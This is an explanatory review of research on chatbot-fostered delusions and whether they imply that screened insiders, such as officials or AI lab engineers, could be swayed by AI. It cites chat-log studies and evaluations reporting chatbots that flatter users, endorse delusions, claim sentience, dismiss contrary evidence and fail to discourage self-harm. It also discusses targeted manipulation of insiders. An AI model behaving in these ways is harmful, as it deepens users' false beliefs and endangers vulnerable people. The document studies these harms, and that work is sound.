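# Do chatbot-fostered delusions in vulnerable users predict whether screened, expert insiders can be swayed by AI?

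## What the inference claims and what it assumes

A chatbot-fostered delusion is a fixed false belief that arose or grew stronger during extended conversation with a chatbot. Accounts of such cases began to spread in spring 2025. In late April, a Reddit user described a partner who claimed to have the answers to the universe, and the thread drew more than 1,500 replies, many of them about friends and relatives in a similar state. Newspapers and magazines soon reported more cases. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of advanced AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects a number of these stories. In one, a mechanic first used ChatGPT for troubleshooting and translation, and it later told him that he had brought it to life and was fighting in a war between darkness and light. In another, a woman who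 had kept her schizophrenia stable went into crisis after ChatGPT convinced her that the diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication.

Some writers argue that because chatbots have led some people into delusion, they could do the same to people in critical positions, such as an official who can order a military strike or an engineer who decides which safeguards an AI system gets. Some reports already concern people closer to such positions. One is about an investor in OpenAI, and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski has posted about an unnamed senior person. Skeptics answer that the known cases come from a small, self-selected and mostly vulnerable group, and that governments and employers try hard to keep vulnerable people out of sensitive jobs.

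### Who counts as an insider

An insider here is a person whose position gives them access to, or authority over, something critical. Screening is any process that removes people before or during employment, and how much of it insiders go through varies widely.

Government staff with security clearances face the most screening. Before they see any secrets, investigators look into their finances, foreign ties, drug use and, within limits, mental health. Elected officials face almost no screening except by voters, and members of the US Congress can see classified material by virtue of their office. Appointed officials usually undergo a background check, but the leader appointing them may be able to overrule a bad result. Employees of AI labs are screened by a hiring process that mostly tests skill. So even if clearance investigations were proven to remove people prone to delusion, we would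 learn little from that about a senator or the head of a research team at an AI company.

### Delusion, psychosis and the press label

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. In the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, the Columbia University psychiatrist Ragy Girgis lists four kinds of symptom, which are delusions, hallucinations, disorganized speech and disorganized behavior, and counts any one of them as psychotic. A specialist told Time that the chatbot cases are "predominantly delusions, not the full gamut of psychosis."

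The press nevertheless calls them "AI psychosis", a term that is not a diagnosis and that people use for quite different things. Jeff Clark, a psychiatrist who spoke to TechRadar for *‘They find themselves obsessed, forgoing sleep and self-care’*, hears it applied to developers who skip sleep to run more AI agents, to people who treat a chatbot as a person with feelings and rights, and to patients with a psychotic disorder who form new delusions while using one. He says clinicians often mean the last group. Anyone who counted cases of "AI psychosis" inside an AI lab without first defining the term would probably end up counting enthusiastic programmers.

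A delusion is also more than a mistaken belief. Girgis rates conviction in unusual ideas from 1 to 100 percent and calls them delusions only at 100. A person at 99 percent still has some doubt that somebody else can work on. *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that psychiatrists also make an exception for odd beliefs that a whole community shares. In its example, a man who thinks demons are attacking him is delusional unless he comes from a culture where many people think so. This exception matters for AI labs. Clark describes the belief that superintelligence is fast approaching as a norm of Silicon Valley's subculture. An engineer who became convinced of something strange about a model after weeks of conversation might well have colleagues who half agreed, and a clinician might then see no delusion.

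The clinical threshold is therefore poorly suited to security purposes. An official who is 80 percent sure that a deputy is a spy has no delusion by Girgis's definition but may still act on the belief. The published cases come mostly from the extreme end of the scale, so we can learn little from them about how often chatbots move people from, say, 30 percent to 80.

### Four roles for the chatbot

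Cases also differ in what the chatbot contributed. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous sorted them into four roles in a 2026 paper for *The Lancet Digital Health*. Torous, who treats psychosis at a Harvard teaching hospital, went through the roles in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026):

- **Catalyst.** The chatbot triggers psychotic symptoms in a person with no history of psychotic illness. Torous calls this the truest form of "AI psychosis".
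- **Amplifier.** The chatbot worsens symptoms in a person who already has a documented history. Torous imagines a patient who is managing an illness well until a make-believe romance with a chatbot takes over the nights, and sleep and friends fall away.
- **Co-author.** Chatbot and user develop a story over time, and the story encourages risky acts. In 2021 a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle intending to kill the queen. Court records later showed that a chatbot had backed up his claim to be an assassin and helped turn the plan into action.
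- **Object.** The delusion is about the chatbot itself, for instance that it is sentient or has supernatural powers. A person who is developing schizophrenia may fix on a chatbot in this way, and taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the illness.

Catalyst and amplifier depend on the user's medical history, while co-author and object describe the content of the conversations, so a single case can have one label from each pair.

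The catalyst cases matter most to the argument about insiders. In these cases the person was well until the conversations began, so a background check would have nothing to find, whereas it might turn up the history involved in an amplifier case. The same is true of any first-episode psychosis (a person's first psychotic illness), whether or not a chatbot contributed to it.

Torous considers catalyst cases very rare, and hard to prove from press reports. After reading the news, Torous expected a wave of patients but did not get one. That is real evidence that such cases are rare, but it may be weaker than it looks. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the research so far, suggest that previously healthy people who form such beliefs may have less in common with schizophrenia patients than with people drawn into conspiracy theories or cults. Social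 influence and confirmation bias would produce the beliefs, with nobody nearby to disagree. If that is right, many of these people would never go to a psychosis clinic, and their psychiatric records would not have predicted the beliefs.

### Two questions that sound alike

People who discuss the danger to insiders tend to conflate two questions: whether some insider will develop a chatbot-fostered delusion, and whether someone could deliberately use a chatbot to sway a particular insider.

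A little arithmetic shows how far apart they are. Suppose each of *n* insiders has the same small probability *p* of being affected in a given year, independently of the rest. The probability that at least one of them is affected is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

As an invented example, if *p* is 1 in 10,000 and there are 20,000 insiders, the chance of at least one case is about 86 percent, although the chance for any particular insider is only 0.01 percent. If screening halves everyone's risk (a relative risk of 0.5 compared with unscreened people), the chance of at least one case falls only to about 63 percent. In a large enough group, then, some insider is likely to be swayed even if each person's risk is small, and even quite good screening may not change that.

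The same sum says almost nothing about deliberate attempts. The base rate, which is how often these delusions occur across the whole population, comes from conversations in which nobody was trying to produce one. A deliberate persuader could pick the target, the moment and the message, all of which might push the odds up. But the persuader also needs the target to reach one specific belief, and accidental cases wander. Yudkowsky and Soares find the same themes again and again: a messianic mission, a chatbot that is a person or a god, a romance. Few such beliefs would lead an official to sign a particular order. (The belief that an AI system is a person who deserves its freedom is an obvious exception at an AI lab.)

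Some situations fall in between, such as when fifty people hold the same password and an attacker can try all of them but needs only one. HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* reports a similar division in a study by the research organization RAND. RAND considers near-term harm to people in key security roles unlikely and targeted manipulation the greater concern.

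### What has to be true

To get from the reported cases to a deliberate attack on an insider, all of the following have to hold, at least in part:

1. The cases are real, and the chatbot was part of their cause.
2. That cause does not depend on traits that screening removes.
3. Expertise does not block it.
4. Delusions that nobody intended tell us something about what a deliberate persuader could achieve.

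The prediction that some insider will eventually be affected needs only the first three assumptions, and the arithmetic above suggests it can hold even if screening and expertise provide considerable protection. The claim about targeted persuasion also needs the fourth. If any of these assumptions is false, insiders could still be swayed, because deliberate persuasion might work on them for reasons unrelated to delusions. Evidence for that would have to come from other sources, such as persuasion experiments.

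According to Augustin and colleagues, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. The chatbot may have triggered the belief, strengthened it, or become part of an illness that was already under way. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found only seven articles on "AI psychosis", of which six were conceptual and the seventh tested chatbots on simulated users. The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* treats the phenomenon as a familiar illness in a new form, but grants that an interactive system reinforces a delusion more easily than older media did.

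Still, the inference requires only that chatbots be a partial cause of the delusions, and even a cautious clinician offers some support for this. Girgis doubts that chatbots create unusual ideas, but thinks they can raise a person's conviction in an existing idea, from 20 percent to 30 or from 99 to 100.

That account also shows why screening is harder than it appears. Asked whether a person would need an existing disorder, a predisposition or an already heightened level of conviction before a chatbot could do this, Girgis answered "Generally, yes." A disorder may appear in medical records, and a predisposition sometimes shows in family history or in traits such as unstable mood and poor reality testing. But a private 60 percent conviction about an odd idea is not recorded in anyone's file. Girgis says that most of us, if not all, hold unusual ideas short of full conviction, so plenty of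 people in responsible jobs must hold them too.

### How Yudkowsky and Soares use the cases

On the companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares use the cases mainly to argue that AI companies do not control what their systems steer toward. They rest this on two observations from August 2025: chatbots fed people's delusions while seeming to know better, and they kept doing so while their developers tried to stop them. This argument is different from the inference about insiders, although Yudkowsky and Soares have done much to publicize the cases and fear AI systems more than almost anyone.

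Yudkowsky and Soares explain "knowing better" with an imaginary man called John. John agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad, and that telling a fragile person they are a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe is the sort of thing that inflames it, but he says exactly that to his fragile friends. They argue that nobody should give John a lot of power, even if his friends would have fallen ill anyway. This is their reply to the objection that hundreds of cases might be coincidence, since about 3 percent of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives and ChatGPT was approaching 200 million daily users.

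Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence on the failure to stop is OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree with and flatter the user. Within three days OpenAI had rewritten the model's standing instructions to forbid such flattery, but most of the reports of delusion that Yudkowsky and Soares cite appeared well after that. The timing is weaker evidence than they suggest, since an article published in June may describe a breakdown that began in March, but they also point to tests from July in which chatbots still slipped into the same behavior. OpenAI later said that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to under 6 percent of prompts designed to elicit them, down from 14.5 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares expected this sort of progress, but they think it hides the symptom without addressing the cause.

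The claim that chatbots "know better" is disputable. It rests on evidence that a chatbot gives the right answer when asked about the problem in the abstract or shown a conversation it took no part in. Allan Brooks, whose delusion grew in conversation with one chatbot, escaped it partly by consulting another, which identified the claims as baseless. Reporters then found that the second chatbot could fall into the same pattern. Perhaps such systems have knowledge that doesn't reliably guide their output, or perhaps a long conversation changes what they produce. The argument requires only that the developers did not want this behavior, which is true in either case.

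The argument about John is not enough to support a conclusion about insiders. John would be just as alarming if all his friends had long psychiatric histories, so the argument can succeed without showing that healthy, screened or expert people are at risk. Yudkowsky and Soares do write in passing that many of the people affected had no history of mental illness and no warning signs, which gives "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy humans. This is the only part of their case that bears directly on insiders, and it has the weakest support. It relies on stories in Futurism and Rolling Stone, and Torous warns that press reports may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical context. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the chatbots show no strategy, since when ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, it does not try to direct the manager's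 money toward producing more such cases.

Yudkowsky came closer to a claim about elites in July 2025. Geoff Lewis, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in OpenAI, had posted about a shadowy organization he said he had uncovered with ChatGPT, and people in the industry feared for his health. Wilkins quotes Yudkowsky's reaction in *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned That AI Use Is Leading to Psychotic Episodes*: "This is not good news about which sort of humans ChatGPT can eat." Yudkowsky allowed that Lewis was probably unusually susceptible for a fund manager, and called the episode "a small iota of bad news". He was arguing against the idea that only people of low status are harmed this way. If Lewis's posts did reflect a chatbot-fostered delusion, his case is enough to refute that idea. It is much weaker evidence about screened insiders, because wealth and status are not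 screening and running a venture fund does not require a security clearance.

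## How a conversation with a chatbot strengthens a false belief

A delusional spiral is a series of exchanges in which the user and the chatbot each lead the other to state a false belief more strongly. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" should count as a distinct illness, reports that most cases begin with harmless everyday use and that users drift away from reality gradually. Screening can help only to the extent that this drift depends on the person rather than the chatbot.

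### One turn of the loop

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. One of them started out discussing physics, came to believe in a self-invented way of seeing into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A conversation can get that far by repeating four steps:

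1. The user floats an idea, perhaps only as a question.
2. The chatbot affirms the idea and elaborates it, adding detail, technical vocabulary and a sense of importance.
3. The user's confidence rises, because the reply looks like support from an outside source.
4. The user's next message starts from the higher confidence and treats the idea as a premise, and the next reply builds on that premise.

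Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) gave an early account of this loop in *Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. They trace the chatbot's agreement to its training. Developers have people rate a chatbot's replies, then adjust the chatbot to produce more of what the raters liked. People tend to like replies that agree with them, so this training makes the chatbot sycophantic. Chatbots also adapt to everything earlier in a conversation, so a user who writes like a prophet tends to get replies in the same style.

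Dohnány and colleagues point to two tendencies in users. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as favoring what one already believes. The other is the habit of attributing feelings and intentions to anything that converses well. The user ends up in an "echo chamber of one", cut off from the correction other people would normally supply.

Experimental evidence supports the third step, the rise in confidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, an old psychological puzzle. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another sequence.

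When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. Only 5.9 percent did with GPT-5.1's default behavior, similar to the 8.4 percent with a chatbot instructed to choose examples that confirmed the participant's guess. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as deliberately sycophantic ones did. When a chatbot was told to flatter but not which examples to give, 11.8 percent found the rule, no worse than with the default, so the choice of examples probably mattered more than the praise.

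A wrong guess about three numbers in a five-minute task with nothing at stake is very different from a delusion. But the participants were ordinary people recruited online, and they became more confident without getting closer to the truth.

### Why even a rational user can spiral

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop requires a flaw in the user's reasoning. They simulated conversations between a chatbot and an ideal Bayesian, an imaginary user who revises every belief exactly as probability theory prescribes.

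The user is unsure about some fact *H*. In their example, *H* = 1 means that vaccines are safe, which is the truth, and *H* = 0 means that they are dangerous. Each round goes as follows:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to current belief. A user who is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot draws several pieces of evidence, such as the day's news stories about vaccines. In the simulations it draws two.
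3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever would most increase the user's belief in the opinion just stated, whether or not it is true. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*H* | reply) ∝ *p*′(reply | *H*) × *p*(*H*)

Here *p*(*H*) is the user's belief in *H* before the reply, and ∝ means "in proportion to". *p*′(reply | *H*) is how likely the user thinks this reply would be if *H* were true. The prime marks it as an estimate based on the user's picture of the chatbot, which may be wrong. A naive user assumes that π is zero.

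π measures sycophancy as the share of replies chosen to please the user. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put it between 50 and 70 percent for leading models. The simulated chatbot only supports whatever the user said last and does not aim to convince anyone of anything in particular.

A naive user starts out 50 percent confident in the false answer. Each piece of evidence favors the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5, so a reply favoring the false answer multiplies the user's odds on it by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. The first such reply raises the user's confidence to 60 percent, the second to 69 and the third to 77. By then the user voices the false belief in about three messages out of four, and a fully sycophantic chatbot supports it every time. Each reply favoring the true answer cancels one of these steps. When replies favoring the false answer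 outnumber those favoring the true one by twelve, the user's confidence passes 99 percent, the point at which Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and they happened half the time when every reply was (π = 1). As a control, the researchers simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also misled users, but less often at every level, so agreeing with the user does more damage than error alone.

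In the model, stopping a chatbot from inventing facts reduces spirals but doesn't end them, because the chatbot can still choose which truths to report. With two pieces of evidence to choose from, at least one favors the false belief 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a chatbot that always cherry-picks can support the belief that often without making a false statement. An impartial chatbot would support it 40 percent of the time. Because the cherry-picking chatbot can support the false belief in more than half of the rounds, a user who keeps voicing that belief will tend to drift further into it.

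**A user who knows about sycophancy.** An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, so must learn about π and *H* together. Such users spiral much less. They do best against the most sycophantic chatbots, because constant agreement makes the sycophancy easy to recognize. When between 10 and 50 percent of replies are sycophantic, spirals remain significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, because enough replies are informative that the user cannot dismiss them all. A sycophantic chatbot restricted to true statements misleads informed users more often than one that invents facts, probably because a misleading selection of facts is harder to detect.

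Probability theory limits how often this can happen, though. If a reasoner starts at even odds and correctly understands how the evidence is produced, the chance of becoming 99 percent sure of a falsehood is at most about 1 in 99. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the levels of sycophancy that the user considers possible. It does not apply to the naive user. In this model, knowing about sycophancy therefore protects users a great deal, more than the paper's title suggests.

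Whether it is worth as much to real people is less clear. Chandra and colleagues note that Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, both began to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy and kept spiraling anyway. Some people simply like being agreed with. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10 percent of the user discussions examined were positive about sycophancy or related behavior. (Evidence on actual experts comes later.)

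### What the model leaves out

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how robust we can expect humans to be. I think that claim is too strong, because the simulated user lacks some defenses that real people have. It has no source of information except the chatbot, never gets bored, and takes every reply as fresh evidence. A person who is merely stubborn, or who asks a colleague, might be harder to mislead.

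The simulated user also starts out 50 percent confident in the false belief, but few people would think they had an even chance of being a prophet. A user who started at one in a thousand would need a net 29 supporting replies instead of 12. Such a user would also voice the idea only about once in a thousand messages, and a sycophantic chatbot would support the truth the rest of the time. So the model explains how a suspicion the user already takes seriously becomes a conviction, which fits Girgis's view that chatbots raise people's confidence in ideas they already hold. It does not explain how someone comes to believe a wholly new idea, because the simulated chatbot never proposes one, though real chatbots do. In one of the 19 chat logs, the chatbot came up with a new physics framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user then developed further.

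Later models fill some of the gaps. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) adds the user's own biases and liking for flattery, and finds that opinion can then flip between two stable states, one of them delusional. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a version by Gallacher in which satisfied users make the chatbot more sycophantic, which speeds up the spiral. It also notes that earlier models leave out the influence of other people, a serious omission when applying them to insiders, because most insiders have colleagues.

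### What the chat logs contain

All of this is theory, but chat logs record real spirals. Moore and colleagues obtained logs from volunteers who answered a survey and from the Human Line Project, a support organization for people harmed by chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 codes for what a message might do and had a language model check every message against them. In a sample of 560, the model's judgments matched those of human raters 78 percent of the time.

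The table gives some of the main frequencies, averaged across participants. The last column shows how many of the language model's flags in the sample were confirmed by most human raters.

| What the message does | Sender | Share of sender's messages | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | Chatbot | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gives the user or the ideas grand significance | Chatbot | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
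| Endorses a delusion | Chatbot | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Implies that the chatbot is sentient | Chatbot | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Treats the chatbot as a person | User | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
| Endorses a delusion | User | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for grand significance is probably much too high, since the raters rejected most of the flags they checked. The figures for praise and claimed sentience are more reliable.

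Chatbots openly dismissed contrary evidence in only 2.7 percent of their messages, but those dismissals could matter a lot. One user brought articles and acquaintances' opinions into a discussion of AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed both and persuaded the user that the discovery had put them in danger.

Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. This is only a correlation, and people already attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and stay longer.

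The study's biggest weakness is that it has no comparison group. Everyone in it reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. Chatbots may well praise contented users in 65 percent of messages too. The researchers had no medical records, but 15 of the 19 participants mentioned in at least five messages that they had, or believed they had, a mental disorder. Raters checked ten of the flags for such mentions and upheld only six, so the true number of participants may be lower. Even so, the count gives little support to the idea that a background check would have found nothing on most of these people.

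### Would the users have followed the same course anyway?

The chatbots in the logs may have merely echoed people who were becoming deluded for other reasons. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 people recruited in the same way. They labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then tried to predict the labels from the preceding messages.

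The researchers compared two statistical models. In both, a delusional message makes further ones more likely, and the effect fades with each turn. In the first model, the user and chatbot influence each other as well as themselves. The second removes the chatbot's influence on the user, roughly matching the skeptic's view that the chatbot doesn't drive the user's delusions. The first model fit the data far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom, where the threshold for significance is about 8.

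A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in less than one turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by a factor of about 1.5, roughly as much as the user's own earlier delusional messages did.

The largest average effect was of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Endorsing a delusion roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot would do so again. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users set off the sharp jumps while the chatbot keeps the delusion going. If so, sycophancy is only part of the problem, because a chatbot also tends to stay consistent with a delusion it has endorsed. This may be one reason Brooks got a better answer from a second chatbot, which had not already endorsed his belief.

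None of this proves that the chatbots caused the delusions. The method shows that the chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, but something else could produce that pattern. Suppose a user in the early stages of mania hints at a grand discovery, too vaguely for the labeling to pick up. The chatbot then states the idea outright, and the user does the same in the next message. The chatbot would look like the source of a belief the user already had. An experiment could test whether chatbots cause delusions, but it would mean trying to make people delusional, which Mehta and colleagues rightly call unethical. Their result counts against the claim that chatbots made no difference, but it doesn't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

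### How newer models behave

Most of the logged conversations were with GPT-4o, so newer models might not have the problem. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying 589 excerpts from 18 users' real conversations. At each user message, they gave the model under test the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. Another language model then checked the reply for 16 behaviors linked to delusion.

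The table shows how often selected models displayed three of these behaviors, in excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had displayed them.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Implies that it is sentient | Praises or encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 61.7% |
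| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 82.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 76.6% |

OpenAI's models improved most. GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, although it still praised the user in most replies. Google's Gemini Pro improved between versions 2.5 and 3.1 but remained well behind. The smaller Gemini Flash-Lite got worse, and its rate of endorsing delusions rose from 47.7 to 61.9 percent. The rates for the three Claude models tested were all between 11 and 16 percent, and Grok 4.20 had the highest rate of any model. Larger or newer models did not reliably behave better.

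Every model did better than the original transcripts, but that comparison is too generous to the models. Even GPT-4o did far better on the replay than in the original conversations, many of which it had produced. This is partly because the researchers had picked the worst stretches, where almost any second attempt would look better. The replay also lacked features of the real product, such as memory of earlier conversations, so it may understate how often these behaviors occur in practice.

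Even GPT-5.4 did worse in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm in 30 percent of replies, and in 41 percent when the researchers included 350 more messages from earlier in the original conversation. A short test can therefore make a model look safer than it is after weeks of use. The evaluation includes no model released after spring 2026, so it doesn't show whether the latest ones have kept up the improvement.

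### Which ingredients screening could remove

Several parts of the loop come from the chatbot, including its sycophancy, its tendency to stay consistent with its earlier errors, and its readiness to claim feelings. Everyone who uses the same product is exposed to these tendencies, whatever their medical history or security clearance. Background checks on users cannot reduce them, though developers can, as GPT-5.4 shows.

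Dohnány and colleagues argue that people with mental health conditions face a higher risk, partly because they may update their beliefs differently and have more trouble testing them against reality. Screening may remove some of these people. But confirmation bias, a liking for praise and a tendency to see minds in machines also contribute, and these are common to almost everyone, so an employer could not reject every candidate who has them.

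Other contributing factors come from a person's circumstances. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), an analysis of 185 real-world reports, isolation was common and companionship was the most frequent reason for using the chatbot. Long hours of use and lost sleep may also contribute. An investigator can ask about a candidate's current circumstances, but someone who has close friends at the time of the interview may be living alone in a new city a year later.

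A great many people use the same few chatbots, and only a small fraction are known to have spiraled, so the chatbots cannot be the whole explanation. Vulnerability, which screening might find, probably explains some of the difference, but luck may also explain some. The simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model are all identical, yet with a fully sycophantic chatbot about half of them become certain of the falsehood and the rest become certain of the truth, so no test beforehand could have told the two groups apart.

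## How cases come to be known and how common they are

Nobody keeps a register of chatbot-fostered delusions. The known cases are those that a journalist, lawyer, support group or doctor happened to come across, and each tends to see a different sort of person. The known cases are therefore not a fair sample of all cases, a problem called a selection effect. Screened insiders will look more vulnerable than they are if people with no psychiatric history are overrepresented in the sample, and safer than they are if it leaves out people who keep their jobs and say little about their beliefs.

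### Who gets counted

Most of the early evidence came from the press. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), which tested how readily language models reinforce delusions, cites a review that found 17 possible cases in media reports, none of them clinically validated. Journalists look for surprising stories, so they are more likely to cover a healthy parent who loses touch with reality after asking a chatbot for help with homework than a patient with schizophrenia whose old delusion now includes ChatGPT. Press reports therefore probably over-represent sudden breakdowns in people with no known history of mental illness, as well as people willing to share their transcripts, and under-represent people who were already ill or only mildly affected.

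*On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the coverage has the hallmarks of a moral panic. It argues that stories about technology corrupting people reliably attract readers, and that several groups have reasons to spread them, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and therapists worried about competition. The post still treats sycophancy as a real fault.

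Lawsuits select even more strongly for severe harm. *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, mentions seven suits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 that alleged psychosis, dependency and suicide. A suit needs serious damage and a victim or family prepared to go public, so deaths are over-represented and people who recovered in a few weeks hardly appear. Plaintiffs must also argue that the product caused the harm, which gives them a reason to play down any earlier illness. But a court can demand full chat logs and medical records, which reporters rarely get.

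The Human Line Project, the support group that supplied many of the chat logs discussed earlier, collects reports through a form on its website. Researchers at King's College London analyzed the reports that came in between August 2025 and February 2026 for *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. After they removed duplicates and empty or very thin responses, 95 reports remained from people who said they had been harmed and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. The two groups gave quite different pictures:

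| Share of reports that mention | First-hand | Second-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| A suspected first mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% |
| An earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | Form did not ask |
| An earlier psychotic disorder | 8.4% | Form did not ask |

People in the middle of a delusion seldom recognize it as one, so first-hand reports come disproportionately from people who have recovered their judgment or never lost it. Second-hand reports depend on someone close enough to notice, and they overrepresent conspicuous cases. A user who lives alone and has stopped answering messages may not appear in either kind of report.

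The paper's overall figure for previous mental illness, 32.4 percent, is too low because it includes second-hand reports. In the first-hand reports, more than half the people had a psychiatric diagnosis of some kind. That undercuts press accounts of breakdowns in people with no history of mental illness, although only about one in twelve had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Nobody verified any of the diagnoses. The figures for a suspected first illness are also unreliable, because the clinicians who read the reports often disagreed about it (kappa was 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement).

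Doctors can check a patient's history, but they see only the people who come to them. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* describes 12 patients whom a doctor named Sakata saw admitted to hospital with severe psychotic symptoms after obsessive chatbot use. They were a relatively small fraction of Sakata's patients, and many had other risk factors, such as mental illness, drug use, pregnancy or infection. Cases drawn from a psychiatric ward will over-represent people like these and miss anyone who holds a strange belief but still goes to work.

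Whether a case becomes known also depends on whether the doctor asks. In an early 2026 survey of members of the Society of Digital Psychiatry, 31 of the 93 who answered said they had treated cases where AI had influenced a patient's beliefs or symptoms. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* also describes these answers as encounters, either directly or through a close colleague, with people using AI for mental health purposes. That is a much weaker claim, and it is unclear which of the two the one-in-three figure represents. Members of a digital psychiatry society are also unusually likely to ask patients about chatbots. With other doctors the subject may never come up, and *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it.

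### What two hospital systems found in their records

Two research teams have searched medical records for mentions of chatbots, a method that doesn't rely on people volunteering their stories. One team, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and kept patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that 73 patients qualified. Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis". Another 17 had used AI without any apparent effect on their illness, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it.

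Of the 28 patients with "AI psychosis", 17 (60.7 percent) were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. This is the study's most important number for the argument about insiders, because a background check could not have found an earlier episode in these patients. However, the raters put 18 of the 28 (64.3 percent) in the amplifier category, for patients whose existing condition the chatbot had made worse. Since 17 and 18 add up to 35, at least seven of the first-episode patients must also have been in this category, and they were probably already unwell before they used the chatbot, even though no doctor had recorded a psychotic episode.

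The high share of first episodes may also have more ordinary explanations. First episodes usually occur in young people, who use chatbots heavily. Doctors also tend to take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have known for years, so they are more likely to record chatbot use. Most of the study's cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period covers more than half of the months searched, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users during it.

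The other search took place in Denmark, where Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard went through the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). Two of the researchers read all 181 notes and identified 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed. Delusions had worsened in 11 of these patients, six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to learn about their symptoms or for company.

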